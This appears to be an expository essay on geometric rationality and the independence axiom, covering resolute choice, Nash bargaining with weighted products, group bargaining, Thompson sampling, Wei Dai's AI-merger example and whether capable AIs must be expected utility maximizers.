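*On The Independence Axiom*, posted in 2026, gives the fullest defense of this escape. It starts from the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that two conditions on choices made over time together imply independence. The first, dynamic consistency, means that the agent carries out the plan it made. The second, consequentialism in Hammond's sense, means that its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. An agent can therefore give up independence and still carry out its plans, as long as it lets possibilities that have already been ruled out affect its choices.

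The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute agent evaluates all its plans at the start, picks the best one and follows it without reconsidering. It can't suffer a sure loss if it knows which offers it will get and never ranks a plan above one that is certain to turn out better. If the plan it picked were sure to do worse than another available plan, it would have picked the other one. *The Case for Convexity*, a LessWrong follow-up from August 2023, claims more broadly that no way of assigning utilities to lotteries permits a Dutch book. A commenter objected that the post works through only one problem, which doesn't prove the claim for other problems.

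The original version of *On The Independence Axiom* also defended sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what it will want later and plans around it. A sophisticated couple would refuse to pay the first penny because they would foresee buying Boston back, but they would then be stuck with Boston as the fallback, even though they prefer the plan with Atlanta. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that such agents can still be money-pumped in the usual sense of paying for something they could have kept for free. For instance, the couple might pay a lawyer to make Atlanta binding when they could simply have gone there. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts the correction in a footnote, which leaves resolute choice as the only real defense of the two.

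Thornley also raised a dilemma from Gustafsson's work on money pumps. When the time comes to carry out the plan, a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or has changed them. Acting against them looks irrational, and changing them doesn't defend the preferences it started with. *On The Independence Axiom* answers that the agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events, so they don't change and the agent never acts against them. The couple can say the same about their plans. Garrabrant gave the same answer about the meaning of "prefer", and it has the same drawback here.

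Another commenter granted that resolute choice is possible but saw no reason to want it. They argued that an agent that ignores what is still achievable passes up something it would prefer in its actual circumstances, and that forgoing such gains is what makes money pumps bad. The coin example counts against this, since the agent that always takes the better option after the toss gives both people less on average. The objection has more force when an agent never had the chance to plan and is asked to honor a bargain it didn't make.

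The post's main example doesn't settle whether an agent that rejects independence can be exploited. It comes from ergodicity economics, Ole Peters's program of judging gambles by how fast a single bettor's wealth grows over time. This leads to logarithmic utility if wealth compounds and linear utility if winnings add up. The author argues that switching between the two violates independence, and that the bettor is safe from exploitation because it follows a single long-run strategy. A commenter replied that someone who always maximizes the logarithm of final wealth would also bet differently in the two settings without breaking any axiom. The author answered that the two agents differ when winnings add up, because the ergodic agent is then exactly risk-neutral, even for bets that are large relative to its wealth.

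That separates the two agents but doesn't establish a violation of independence, so the couple remain the clearer example. The author later describes the ergodic agent as having preferences over the process that generates the wealth as well as the final amounts. The independence axiom concerns lotteries over outcomes, and an agent that treats identical lotteries differently because of the process behind them has no single ranking of lotteries to test. A second commenter argued that the theory instead fails completeness, because no single transformation lets it compare a compounding gamble with an additive one. Someone else noted that keeping to a plan proves nothing by itself, because agents that obey independence also do so.

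Updatelessness doesn't require giving up independence either. An updateless agent can rank its possible policies by expected utility, and the first write-up of updateless decision theory had it do so. Garrabrant regards this as a leftover. In a December 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, he called expected utility maximization a mistake, because every argument for it that he knew of assumed that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it observes that it isn't in them. Someone replying in that discussion drew a more modest conclusion. An agent that makes one choice of policy at the start has no other choices for that one to be consistent with, so arguments from consistency can't determine whether it should rank policies by adding utilities across possible worlds, by multiplying them, or in some other way.

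### Weaker axioms

A theorem deriving the geometric rule from some weaker set of axioms, much as the VNM theorem derives expected utility, would help. Garrabrant looked for part of one in April 2023, in *Concave Utility Question*. He kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaced independence with two weaker conditions. The first is that a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two, and the second is that if one lottery is strictly better, mixing it into the worse one is a strict improvement. Independence implies both, but it also prevents a mixture from being better than both its parts, which the weaker conditions allow. For example, if Alice and Bob had no chance of California, a 75% chance of Boston and a 25% chance of Atlanta would score 0.1875, compared with 0.18 for Boston and 0.12 for Atlanta.

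He hoped to show that an agent satisfying these conditions maximizes some concave function of lotteries, meaning that a mixture scores at least as high as the weighted average of its parts' scores. The geometric rule has this property. Quasi-concavity is weaker and requires only that a mixture score at least as high as its lower-scoring part.

One of the answers proves that the first weak condition is enough to guarantee a quasi-concave utility function when there are finitely many outcomes. Every lottery is a mixture of definite outcomes and can't be worse than all of them, so some definite outcome is the worst lottery. The proof then shows that a best lottery exists too, and that mixtures of the two never get worse as the share of the best one increases. By continuity, every other lottery is exactly as good as one of these mixtures, so its utility can be defined as the share of the best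 lottery in that mixture.

Concavity turned out not to follow. Alex Mennen first showed that the conditions don't guarantee a continuous function, with an agent that finds all lotteries equally good except the certainty of one particular outcome, which it likes less. Garrabrant then dropped the demand for continuity and found a counterexample to concavity himself. Take lotteries between two outcomes, let x be the probability of the first, and let

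u(x) = ½ − (x − ⅓)³(x − ⅔).

This function rises until x is 7/12 and then falls, and the preferences it describes satisfy all the conditions. But no relabeling of the utilities can make it concave. Its slope drops to zero at x = ⅓ and then increases again, which can't happen in a concave function. Relabeling could remove that flat spot only by stretching the scale infinitely at the value ½. The function has the same value at x = ⅔, on its way down, so the stretching would make the drop there infinitely steep, which a concave function can't be between its endpoints.

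Garrabrant doubted that any simple extra axiom would guarantee concavity, which seemed to him to need "more structure that does not translate well to a preference relation". He therefore has a defense against Dutch books but no replacement for the VNM theorem. Even a proof of concavity would not have singled out the geometric rule, because an agent that maximizes the lowest of several people's expected utilities also satisfies all of his weaker conditions and has a concave function.

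## Later work on combining agents, and its use for AI design

Garrabrant looked for weaker axioms governing a single agent's preferences, while in 2024 StrivingForLegibility, the LessWrong user who proved the theorem about other averages, started from groups. In posts on what they call geometric utilitarianism, they require only that a group choose something Pareto optimal, since otherwise it could make one member better off without making anyone else worse off. It follows that the group is maximizing some weighted product of its members' utilities, provided that every member's utility is above zero.

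### Weighted sums and weighted products

The posts respond to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Suppose that every member of a group satisfies the VNM axioms and that the group's own preferences satisfy them too. Suppose also that whenever all the members find one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

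φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + …,

in which no weight is negative. The reason is that each member's expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and so is the group's. If the group's ranking depends only on how its members fare, its utility has to be a linear function of theirs.

For the geometric counterpart, plot each available option as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. The group may randomize, so any mixture of two available points is also available, which makes the set convex. For any Pareto optimal point p in such a set, there are Harsanyi weights φ that give p the highest weighted sum. If everyone's utility at p is positive, p also maximizes the weighted product

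u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × …, where wᵢ = pᵢφᵢ / (p₁φ₁ + p₂φ₂ + …).

A short proof uses the fact that a geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic average of the same numbers. For any other option u, each member has a ratio of their utility at u to their utility at p. The arithmetic average of these ratios, using the weights w, equals the weighted sum at u divided by the weighted sum at p, so it is at most 1. Their geometric average is therefore also at most 1, so u scores no higher than p. If all the weights are positive, no other option ties with p.

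StrivingForLegibility's main example is dividing $100 between Alice and Bob, whose utilities are both linear in money. If Alice has a weight of 0.7 and Bob 0.3, maximizing the weighted sum gives Alice all $100, because each dollar adds 0.7 if she gets it and 0.3 if Bob does. Bob would get everything if his weight were even slightly above 0.5, and at equal weights every split ties. Maximizing the weighted product gives Alice $70 and Bob $30. That split scores 70^0.7 × 30^0.3 ≈ 54.3, compared with 50 for an even split and 0 for giving either of them everything. If Alice's weight rises to 0.71, she gets one more dollar.

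The contrast is less sharp when people value each extra dollar less than the last. If Alice's and Bob's utilities were the square roots of what they receive, the weighted sum would give Alice about $84 and Bob about $16, a compromise that breaks no axiom. Diminishing value doesn't lead to a compromise over a single hat or concert ticket, because expected utility is always linear in the probability of getting it.

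StrivingForLegibility suggests reading Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result. On this reading, when the trade-off is linear, no weights are acceptable to everyone, so a group that obeys the VNM axioms can't represent a voluntary agreement. That is slightly too strong. Alice and Bob could use equal weights, which make all splits tie, and then break the tie evenly, though the fairness would come entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

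### Choosing the weights beforehand

StrivingForLegibility compares the geometric result to the VNM theorem, but the geometric result constrains behavior much less. The VNM theorem provides one utility function that must account for all of an agent's choices, so a few choices can show that an agent has no such function. The geometric theorem finds weights for one choice from one set of options. If a group gives Alice $99 today and $1 tomorrow, both choices maximize a weighted product, but with different weights. Weighted sums constrain behavior just as little, since every Pareto optimal choice from a convex set also maximizes a weighted sum.

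The rule therefore guides a decision only if someone fixes the weights before seeing the answer. Nash bargaining does this by setting them equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival bargaining rule, gives each party the same fraction of the most they could have gotten. StrivingForLegibility points out that this solution also maximizes a weighted product, but calculating its weights requires finding the solution first.

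The zero points, which already affect a single agent's choices, also have to be set. Suppose Bob would get $20 without an agreement and Alice would get nothing. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they divide the remaining $80, so Alice gets $56 and Bob gets $24 on top of his $20, for a total of $44. Bob gets $14 more than before, even though the weights are the same.

Pollution shows why choosing the zero point is a moral question. If Alice may pollute by default, Bob has to pay her to stop, but if clean air is the default, she has to pay him for permission. StrivingForLegibility divides the moral problem into three parts: deciding which options are permissible, choosing the weights, and combining the two into a decision. StrivingForLegibility claims to have solved only the third.

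### Groups that bargain with groups

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, by the LessWrong user MorgneticField, considers bargaining between groups. MorgneticField reads Garrabrant as hoping that how people are grouped won't matter, but finds that it does.

Let B and C be the scores of two groups, each a weighted product of its members' gains from belonging. Let b and c be the scores they would get without working together. When the groups bargain, they maximize

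(B − b)(C − c) = BC − cB − bC + bc.

If the groups have equal weight, their members would maximize BC in one large bargain. The term bc is a constant, so it doesn't affect the choice, but the two cross terms can. They disappear only if b and c are both zero, which would mean each group had at least one member who gained nothing from belonging to it.

For example, suppose each group has two members. Each member would get 0 alone and 2 if the groups worked separately. A group's score is the geometric average of its members' gains.

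| | Each member of the first group | Each member of the second group | One large bargain | Two groups bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 5 | 5 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Option Y | 9 | 3 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 7 × 1 = 7 |

The four people bargaining together would choose Y, but the two groups would choose X. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the groups measure gains from a higher starting point, and the second group can reasonably resist an option that barely improves on working alone. But someone designing a procedure for a federation, for example, has to decide whether the parties are citizens or states, and geometric rationality has no rule for choosing between them.

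Even individuals have no obvious fallback when there are more than two of them. Two may want to go ahead without the third, so what each would get without an agreement among all of them depends on which smaller agreements are possible. MorgneticField avoids this problem by assuming that everyone works alone if anyone refuses, and lists the general case as an open question.

### Where adding stops and multiplying starts

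Garrabrant himself thinks an agent should multiply by default but add within certain clusters. In *Geometric Exploration Arithmetic Exploitation*, another post in the sequence, he calls the edge of a cluster the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. Within a cluster, the parts may exploit each other, meaning the agent maximizes their total regardless of which part benefits.

His example of clusters that are too big is an agent learning about its surroundings. Suppose it assigns 60% probability to the hypothesis that wolves will eat it if it takes a certain path, and 40% to the hypothesis that the path is safe and the best route. If it adds utility across the hypotheses and the wolves are bad enough, it never takes the path, so it never learns whether the wolves are there. With Thompson sampling, it takes the path with 40% probability. The calculation is the same as for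 the $100 split, except that the agent divides probability instead of money. If x is the probability of taking the path, x^0.4 × (1 − x)^0.6 is highest at x = 0.4. When no wolves appear, the agent lowers the probability it assigns to the wolf hypothesis, and it eventually takes the path almost every time.

MorgneticField uses the same division to explain Kelly betting. A bettor with $100 who thinks heads has a 60% chance could put $60 on heads and $40 on tails. At even money, the $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

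Thompson sampling works less well if the wolves are real, since the agent then has a 40% chance of being eaten on the first day. Garrabrant's model assumes the agent gets good feedback on what it cares about and tries to maximize only the next day's reward. These assumptions suit a system that chooses advertisements better than they suit one whose mistakes are irreversible.

Clusters can also be too small. Garrabrant warns that an agent might then take actions in proportion to their utilities, "effectively never maximizing at all." MorgneticField imagines an agent with ten equally weighted parts, each wanting a different good, such as dollars, bananas or pearls. If each action can produce only one good, the agent may take each action a tenth of the time. The product ignores scale, so this holds even if one action produces a thousand bananas and another a single pearl.

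Garrabrant thinks the right boundary depends on context and differs for a person's subagents, family and country. MorgneticField would prefer a theory without a boundary, built entirely from parts that each count one thing in the world. One attempt is a thermostat that maximizes T × (197.2 − T), where T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The product is highest at 98.6, a healthy body temperature, although one part maximizes heat and the other minimizes it. The thermostat works only between 0 and 197.2 degrees, because outside that range one factor is negative and that part would not cooperate. The range is wide enough for a human body, but MorgneticField still regards it as a limitation in a general theory.

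### Merging two AIs

An AI version of the Alice and Bob example appeared before Garrabrant's sequence, in Wei Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Dai considered two AIs that might do better by merging into one than by trading. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favorite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both will fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

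Suppose an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples could merge instead of going to war. The merged AI would have a 90% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 91% chance if it pursued staples. If it maximized the sum of the two utilities, it would pursue staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. Changing the weights on the utilities only changes which AI refuses, unless the two goals tie exactly. If the merged AI chose its goal by a fair coin flip, the paperclip AI would have a 45% chance of getting what it wants and the staple AI a 45.5% chance. Both would prefer this to a war that each had a 30% chance of winning. But an ordinary expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its results, so Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that standard theory calls irrational.

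When Dai posted the example under Garrabrant's case against independence, a commenter asked why each AI should need a chance close to 50%, since an AI that expects to win a war 30% of the time should accept anything better than 30%. The commenter is right, and Nash bargaining allows for this by measuring each AI's gains from the expected outcome of war. If the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning and the staple AI 20%, the product of their gains would be highest with about a 72% chance of pursuing paperclips.

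The more damaging reply is that the AIs can hand over their resources, flip a coin they both trust and then build an AI that maximizes whichever utility function wins. The new AI satisfies all the VNM axioms, and each of the old ones gets the odds it agreed to. Dai accepted that this technically works but found it unsatisfying, because the two AIs jointly have non-VNM preferences and have to pick the compromise themselves. But that may be an advantage for a designer, because people could argue about fairness before building the system and then give it a simpler job.

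Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a better reason for dissatisfaction in 2025, in work on agents composed of smaller agents. If Alice and Bob merge into an expected utility maximizer, it no longer respects their interests separately. They can choose a weighted average of their utilities, or randomize among several averages, but they can't make it value fairness between them. Ngo thinks this makes merging very risky unless they can consider every possibility in advance, which in practice they never can. Weights that serve both well with the options they know about may leave Bob with nothing when a new option appears, as in the $100 split.

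Ngo says Garrabrant's rejection of independence rests on similar reasoning. The argument counts against flipping a coin once and then forgetting about fairness. But unforeseen possibilities are also a difficulty for Garrabrant, because Alice and Bob have no earlier plan for them. When they work out what they would have agreed to, they may remember their old bargaining positions differently.

### Must capable AIs obey the axioms?

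Designers would have less choice about whether to build an expected utility maximizer if every sufficiently capable AI became one anyway. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the claim that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom from the common claim in AI safety that sufficiently advanced AIs will satisfy it. The VNM theorem establishes neither claim. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they depend on substantive assumptions that could be false.

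Another LessWrong post, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, suggests that minds could develop in several stable ways. Its tentative example is an economy, which has no fixed utility function. Somebody who cares a lot about a possible event may spend money preparing for it and so have less influence if it doesn't happen. The economy's preferences in that case depend on how likely the event was, which violates independence in the same way as Alice and Bob's choice of city. Economies nonetheless become more powerful over time. The author knows of no mathematics for how an economy would protect itself against thieves or invading armies, but also knows of none for how a VNM agent would keep its own parts from taking over.

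In the comments, habryka defended the orthodox view, arguing that nobody should pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back unless they really like taxi rides. Habryka thinks people mistake the VNM axioms for a blueprint of a mind, when the test is roughly whether someone can make a Dutch book against the agent. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, replied that this argument applies only to an agent that cares exclusively about how the world turns out. An agent that also cares about how it behaves can know that it is exploitable and still want to behave that way.

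Independence was the only assumption to which habryka saw an interesting challenge, and he said he liked Garrabrant's exploration of it. Another commenter thought that Dutch books put some pressure on a mind, but less than being made of parts or being part of something bigger does.

The economy is an example of something powerful without a utility function, but it isn't a single AI that can rewrite itself. One commenter worried that self-modifying AIs would drift towards expected utility maximization even if it were no more rational than the alternatives, because agents that care only about results tend to strengthen whatever helps them get results. If so, a designer who built an AI to bargain fairly would also have to keep it from removing that feature.

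### What a design would have to specify

If an AI bargains on behalf of the people it affects, everyone with a positive weight must do at least as well as they would without an agreement, so including someone gives them a veto. StrivingForLegibility thinks people should have a veto over the sharing of their medical records but not over someone else's change of hairstyle, and that for pollution the consent of a group may be enough, even if some members object. They would rather nobody built a single powerful system to make all our choices. They also would not want any system that understands human preferences to maximize a weighted sum and ignore everything else.

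People may not know the weights in advance. A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* gave the example of designing a vase that should be light, strong, cheap and beautiful. Engineers usually combine such goals into one weighted sum before they start, but they may learn how they want to trade strength against beauty only when they can compare finished vases. The commenter was criticizing weighted sums, but geometric weights have the same problem. Letting people revise the weights after seeing the options would be more realistic, but they could then justify almost any Pareto optimal choice.

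People have a reason to lie about their zero points. In the $100 split, Bob gains $14 if the AI believes he has a $20 fallback, whether or not he does. A designer could avoid this by setting the zero points without asking anyone, but would then have to decide questions like whether Alice has a right to pollute.

Besides choosing where to add and where to multiply, the designer has to choose which decisions to group into one bargain. Suppose the AI will make two decisions that affect Alice and Bob. Alice values getting her way at 9 on the first and 1 on the second, and Bob's values are the reverse. If the AI flips a fair coin for each decision, each person's expected total is 5. If it treats the two decisions as one bargain, Alice can have the first and Bob the second, and both get 9. Larger bargains allow more of these trades, but they are harder to calculate and depend more on guesses about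 which decisions will come up.

Finally, the AI must remember the plan it is carrying out so that it can keep its bargains, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out. An AI that helped Alice and Bob choose a city would have to remember, after the California offer fell through, that Bob once had an 80% chance of getting it. If it forgot this, it would recommend Boston, and Alice would lose what she had been promised for supporting the move to California.
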